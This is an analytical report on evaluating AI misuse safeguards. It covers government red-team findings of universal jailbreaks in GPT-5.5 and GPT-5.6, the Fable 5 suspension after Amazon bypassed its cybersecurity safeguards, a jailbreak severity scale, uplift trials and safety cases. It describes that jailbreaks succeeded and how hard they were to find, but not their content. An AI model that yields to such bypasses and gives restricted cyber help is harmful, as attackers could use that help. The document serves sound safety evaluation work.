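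Getting past a classifier matters less if the attack also makes the model's answers much worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 that lowered its accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 74.2%, one to 49% and the other to 32.3%. But Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that the most capable models keep most of their ability when jailbroken, so developers shouldn't count on attacks to make the answers worse.

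### Tests by government institutes

UK AISI tests several companies' safeguards, which provides a useful check on the companies' own results. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises the institute's findings up to December 2025. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, but every system they tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Davies also reported that the team had broken every frontier system it tested, although the attacks had become much harder.

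In 2026, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test, including multi-step tasks in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. The institute couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem, so its result is evidence only about the earlier safeguards.

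Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute's testers also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and added mitigations. These close the routes the testers found, but others probably remain, since the testers found another in each of several rounds.

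Anthropic reported at launch that the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 during a short initial test. It also reported that a separate bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The results may differ because government specialists are better at finding jailbreaks than most bounty hunters.

The time an expert needs to find an attack is a poor measure of protection unless the developer can also find and fix published attacks quickly. A novice may never find an attack that took an expert several hours, but if the expert publishes it, the next user may need only a few minutes to copy it.

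The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them in June 2026. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but its summary of their view doesn't include the number of attempts, successes or hours.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5 was largely about whether a bypass gave anyone help they couldn't get elsewhere. Two days after the launch on 9 June, Amazon told senior US officials that its researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted cybersecurity information from the model. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud provider, but also a competitor. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or because the government had asked for feedback.

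On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) also cites a source familiar with Anthropic, who said the company was given 90 minutes to remove the model and had not been told earlier of a national security threat. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites officials who said attempts to persuade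 Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily had lasted almost 24 hours. It also cites a report that the government suspected a China-linked group of using the same bypass. The evidence for that suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic's later tests supported this argument, as several weaker models matched the results in Amazon's report.

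Anthropic made these comparisons itself and had a strong interest in the result. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, gave its position some outside support. She read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). But Anthropic gave her the report, and her comment doesn't confirm the results for the other models.

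The comparisons cover only the outputs in Amazon's report. If they are right, those outputs added little to what an attacker could already get. The comparisons can't show what the same technique would have produced in a search for harder vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no capability unique to its Mythos-class models, but judging that claim would require tests on harder targets.

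Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" and allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocked over 99% of attempts using one known attack, but this figure doesn't cover new techniques. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts with the same technique are probably not independent, and Anthropic says the answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs.

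Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, the fallback model, lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that are passed to it from Fable 5. That may be true of the hardest requests. But Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was among the models that could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so it could give much the same help as Fable 5 in finding them, unless its own safeguards blocked the request.

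If Anthropic's comparisons are correct, the new classifier prevented almost no harm from the reported attack and flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The classifier may have been necessary to get the model back online, but that is a different benefit from reducing risk. The case for it as a safety measure depends on whether the attack technique could have gotten something more harmful from the model.

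### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how severe the bypass was. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

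| Axis | Question | Example of a low score | Example of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools can do the same | It significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
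| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. A jailbreak might work only for someone very good at manipulating language models, yet produce an exploit that would impress a security expert. That jailbreak would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization.

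The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The final level can be higher, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but it can't be lower. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, even if it is public and works every time.

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that lets a model find the vulnerability before any other tool can is serious, but one that lets a model find it today is rated CJS-0.

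By this reasoning, the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension would probably get CJS-0 if other public models could do everything in Amazon's report. The rating would then depend almost entirely on a comparison that Anthropic ran on its own product. The rule against lowering the final level doesn't prevent a developer from scoring capability gain too low at the start. An outside tester such as CAISI or UK AISI could run the comparison instead.

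0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty programme for AI vulnerabilities, describes another scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and is based on how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the outputs are. The scale doesn't account for whether the attacker could have got the output elsewhere, so a jailbreak that gets textbook material from many models could score well on it and still be a CJS-0.

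A shared scale would also make it easier to check whether governments treat companies alike. Forkast objected that OpenAI could release GPT-5.6 widely after UK AISI had found jailbreaks possibly more severe than the one that led to Fable 5 being taken offline. The available descriptions partly support this criticism, since a universal jailbreak that works on long agent tasks should score higher for breadth than a bypass used to find a few known vulnerabilities. However, OpenAI had mitigated the reported attacks before release, while Anthropic's model was already public when Amazon reported the problem.

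### Uplift trials

Uplift is the ability that a model gives someone beyond what they could do without it. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to groups, give some groups access to a model, and compare how well the groups do on a task related to the harm. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may already be more skilled or motivated.

A trial that compares people using an unrestricted model with people using no model can show whether the model's help would matter, but not what the restricted mode achieves, because nobody in the trial uses that mode. Measuring its effect requires a third group that uses the deployed system, including its fallback model, and is allowed to try to get round the safeguards. The success rates below are invented.

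| Group | Succeeded at the task |
|---|---|
| Existing tools only | 10% |
| Strong model with its restricted mode | 12% |
| Strong model without restrictions | 30% |

The unrestricted model adds 20 percentage points to the success rate, and the restricted mode removes 18 of them. These figures depend on which existing tools the comparison group can use. If that group also had a good open-weight model and 26% of its members succeeded, the unrestricted model would add only 4 points. Once similar models are freely available, a trial that gives the comparison group only a search engine will therefore overstate how much a block prevents.

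Trials like this need many participants when success is rare. Researchers need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10%. A trial with 40 people per group could easily miss that rise, so its finding of "no significant uplift" would be weak evidence of safety.

Researchers can't ask people to carry out a real attack, so they have to use a harmless task that needs similar skills, such as growing a safe microbe or breaking into a practice network. Success at that task may not predict success at a real attack, and volunteers who are paid to take part for a few weeks probably behave differently from someone determined to cause harm.

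### Safety cases for misuse safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. It can combine the separate tests into one estimate of that risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one for a hypothetical AI assistant. It considers novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A misuse attempt counts if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

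The developer begins with a red team, whose members try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer records how many requests each member gets answered over time, with partial credit for partly useful answers. Constant bans would interrupt this work, so members keep their accounts, and the developer adds the delay that each ban would have caused. A separate team measures that delay by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

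The resulting curves show how long it takes to get help despite the safeguards. The developer then estimates how many people would keep trying that long and how likely they would be to succeed. In the invented example below, 100 novices a year attempt an attack, and getting around the safeguards takes five months.

| Time the person will spend | People | Success without the assistant | With an unrestricted assistant | With safeguards |
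|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 6 months | 30 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 24 months | 10 | 1% | 10% | 8% |
| Expected successful attacks per year | | 0.13 | 1.66 | 0.83 |

Getting past the safeguards takes five months. Someone willing to spend six months therefore has only one month left, which cuts their chance of success from 2% to 0.1%, while someone willing to spend two years still has 19 months. The unrestricted assistant adds 1.53 expected attacks a year (1.66 − 0.13), and the assistant with safeguards adds 0.70. The safeguards remove about 54% of the added risk, and about three-quarters of that reduction comes from people who would have given up within six months.

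In this model, the six hours that UK AISI needed to break GPT-5.5's safeguards would hardly affect anyone's plans. A novice would probably need far longer than the institute's experts, and bans would add to the delay, but a published jailbreak could almost eliminate it. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep red-teaming after launch, pay for reported jailbreaks and retrain the classifiers every 24 hours. The developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them.

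The safety case also has to cover the time between a new attack and the fix. Clymer and colleagues assume, as an arbitrary example, that the developer can bring the risk back down within a month. If the safeguards in the table stopped working entirely for that month, the assistant would add about 0.13 expected attacks (1.53/12). The developer has to show that the total stays below its limit even then. After Amazon's report, Anthropic had a new classifier ready in 18 days, but Fable 5 was offline throughout, so this is little evidence of how quickly the company could fix a model in use.

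The argument depends on several assumptions that real tests can contradict. One is that the safeguards in the evaluation are no stronger than the deployed ones, which UK AISI couldn't check for GPT-5.5 because of the configuration problem. Another is that the assistant adds danger only by helping novices. That would be hard to defend for Fable 5, since Anthropic widened its biology safeguards partly out of concern about well-resourced attackers.

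The numbers are also only as accurate as the experts' guesses about how many people would attempt an attack and how long they would persist. If ten times as many people were willing to spend two years on an attack, the safeguards in the example would leave most of the added risk in place. A safety case lets critics dispute a specific number instead of the developer's overall confidence, though the uncertainty remains.

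### Attackers who switch and defenders who can't

A block can also become less useful after launch as other models catch up. In a 2026 comparison on cybersecurity tasks, UK AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. An open-weight model runs on the user's own computers, so its developer can't put a classifier in front of it or ban the user.

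If that gap persists, restricting a new cybersecurity capability may deny it to attackers for about half a year. That delay is still useful because defenders with trusted access to the stronger model can use it to find and fix vulnerabilities. After that, the restriction prevents less and less, while legitimate users still lose answers. Developers should therefore review their restrictions as open models improve, which is also implied by Anthropic's rule about vulnerabilities that other models can find.

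The gap varies by model and field. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, another open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading US closed models on cybersecurity. In biology, a developer can leave dangerous data out of an open model's training. UK AISI reported in October 2026 that this worked well for protein models and left their other abilities largely intact, but that fine-tuning might undo it. Attackers also need the hardware and skill to run a large model, so comparing test scores probably overstates how many can switch.

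Blocking defenders can increase risk directly. Suppose a rule blocks 1,000 searches for software vulnerabilities, 10 by attackers and 990 by defenders, and one search in ten would have found a serious flaw. If neither group has other tools, the rule stops attackers from finding one flaw and defenders from finding 99. If 80% of each group switches to another model, those numbers fall to 0.2 and about 20, but the ratio stays the same.

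The balance gets worse if attackers can switch models more easily than defenders. For example, a bank may forbid its staff to send code to an unapproved model, while criminals face no such restriction. If 95% of attackers but only half of the defenders switch, the ratio rises to 990 to one. The mode could still reduce risk, because a flaw that an attacker has found can do far more damage than one nobody has found yet, but that difference in damage would have to be very large to offset a ratio of 990 to one.

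Anthropic argues that finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers, and cites the US government's similar view. The balance is different for writing exploits, because a defender can often fix a flaw without an exploit. Anthropic's rule for Fable 5.1 also treats the two differently. It allows vulnerability searches, which were most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June.
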